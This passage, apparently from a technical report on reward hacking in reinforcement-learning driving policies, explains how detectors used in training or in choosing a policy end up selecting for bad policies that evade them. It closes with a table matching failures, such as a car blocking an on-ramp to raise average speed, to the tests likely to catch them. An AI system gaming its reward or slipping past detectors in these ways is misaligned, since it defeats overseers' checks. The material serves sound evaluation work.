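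Subtracting a detector's score from the proxy reward creates another proxy reward. Training will favour policies that have a high proxy return and a low detector score, including bad policies that the detector misses. With the averaged distance above, for example, a policy could behave exactly like the trusted one for most of the drive and misbehave briefly where that gained the most proxy reward. Such policies may be rare before the detector is used in training, so its measured error rate looks low, but training then selects for them.

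Retraining until a policy passes a detector can select for bad policies that the detector misses, even if the detector never enters the reward. Suppose nine in ten training runs produce a bad policy, and the detector correctly classifies 90% of good policies and 90% of bad ones. A developer who keeps retraining until a policy passes will end up with a bad one half the time, because bad policies that pass ($0.9\times0.1$) are as common as good ones that pass ($0.1\times0.9$).

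Lu and colleagues provide a mild example. When they steered their final model five times as strongly, the rise in speed return grew from 8.15 to 14.10, but average speed fell from 94.7% to 89.1% of the recorded speed. They therefore reported their main results at the weaker setting. This was reasonable, but it means the 94.7% is not entirely independent evidence that the model behaves well.

A test can still be worth using in training. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from a base policy is essentially a detector built into the reward, and it prevented the blocked ramp. But a low penalty at the end of training shows only that the policy learned to keep it low. To find out whether the driving improved, the developer needs another measure that did not influence training or the choice of policy.

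### Which test catches which failure

The table matches failures described in earlier sections with the tests most likely to reveal them. The matches are judgements based on how each test works, since no study described here compares all the tests.

| Failure | Test likely to catch it | Test likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Car blocks the on-ramp to raise average speed | Longest wait of any car; preferences between whole drives | Average speed; search for collisions |
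| Car waits at green lights for reward | Minimal edit, once somebody notices the waiting | Collision counts |
| Car passes a red light in the oncoming lane | Second rule set, followed by a review of recordings | Any count that uses the training simulator's own rule |
| Car takes corners at impossible speeds | Second simulator with realistic tyre grip | Minimal edit in the original simulator |
| Self-play policy expects other cars to give way | Traffic that the policy did not train with; comparison with a policy that imitates people | Any test among copies of the policy |
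| Reward makes crashes too cheap | Break-even crash distance, calculated from the formula | Preferences between drives that contain no crashes |
| Driving gets worse late in training | Held-out measures tracked throughout training, as a guide to stopping early | Training return; a single test early in training |
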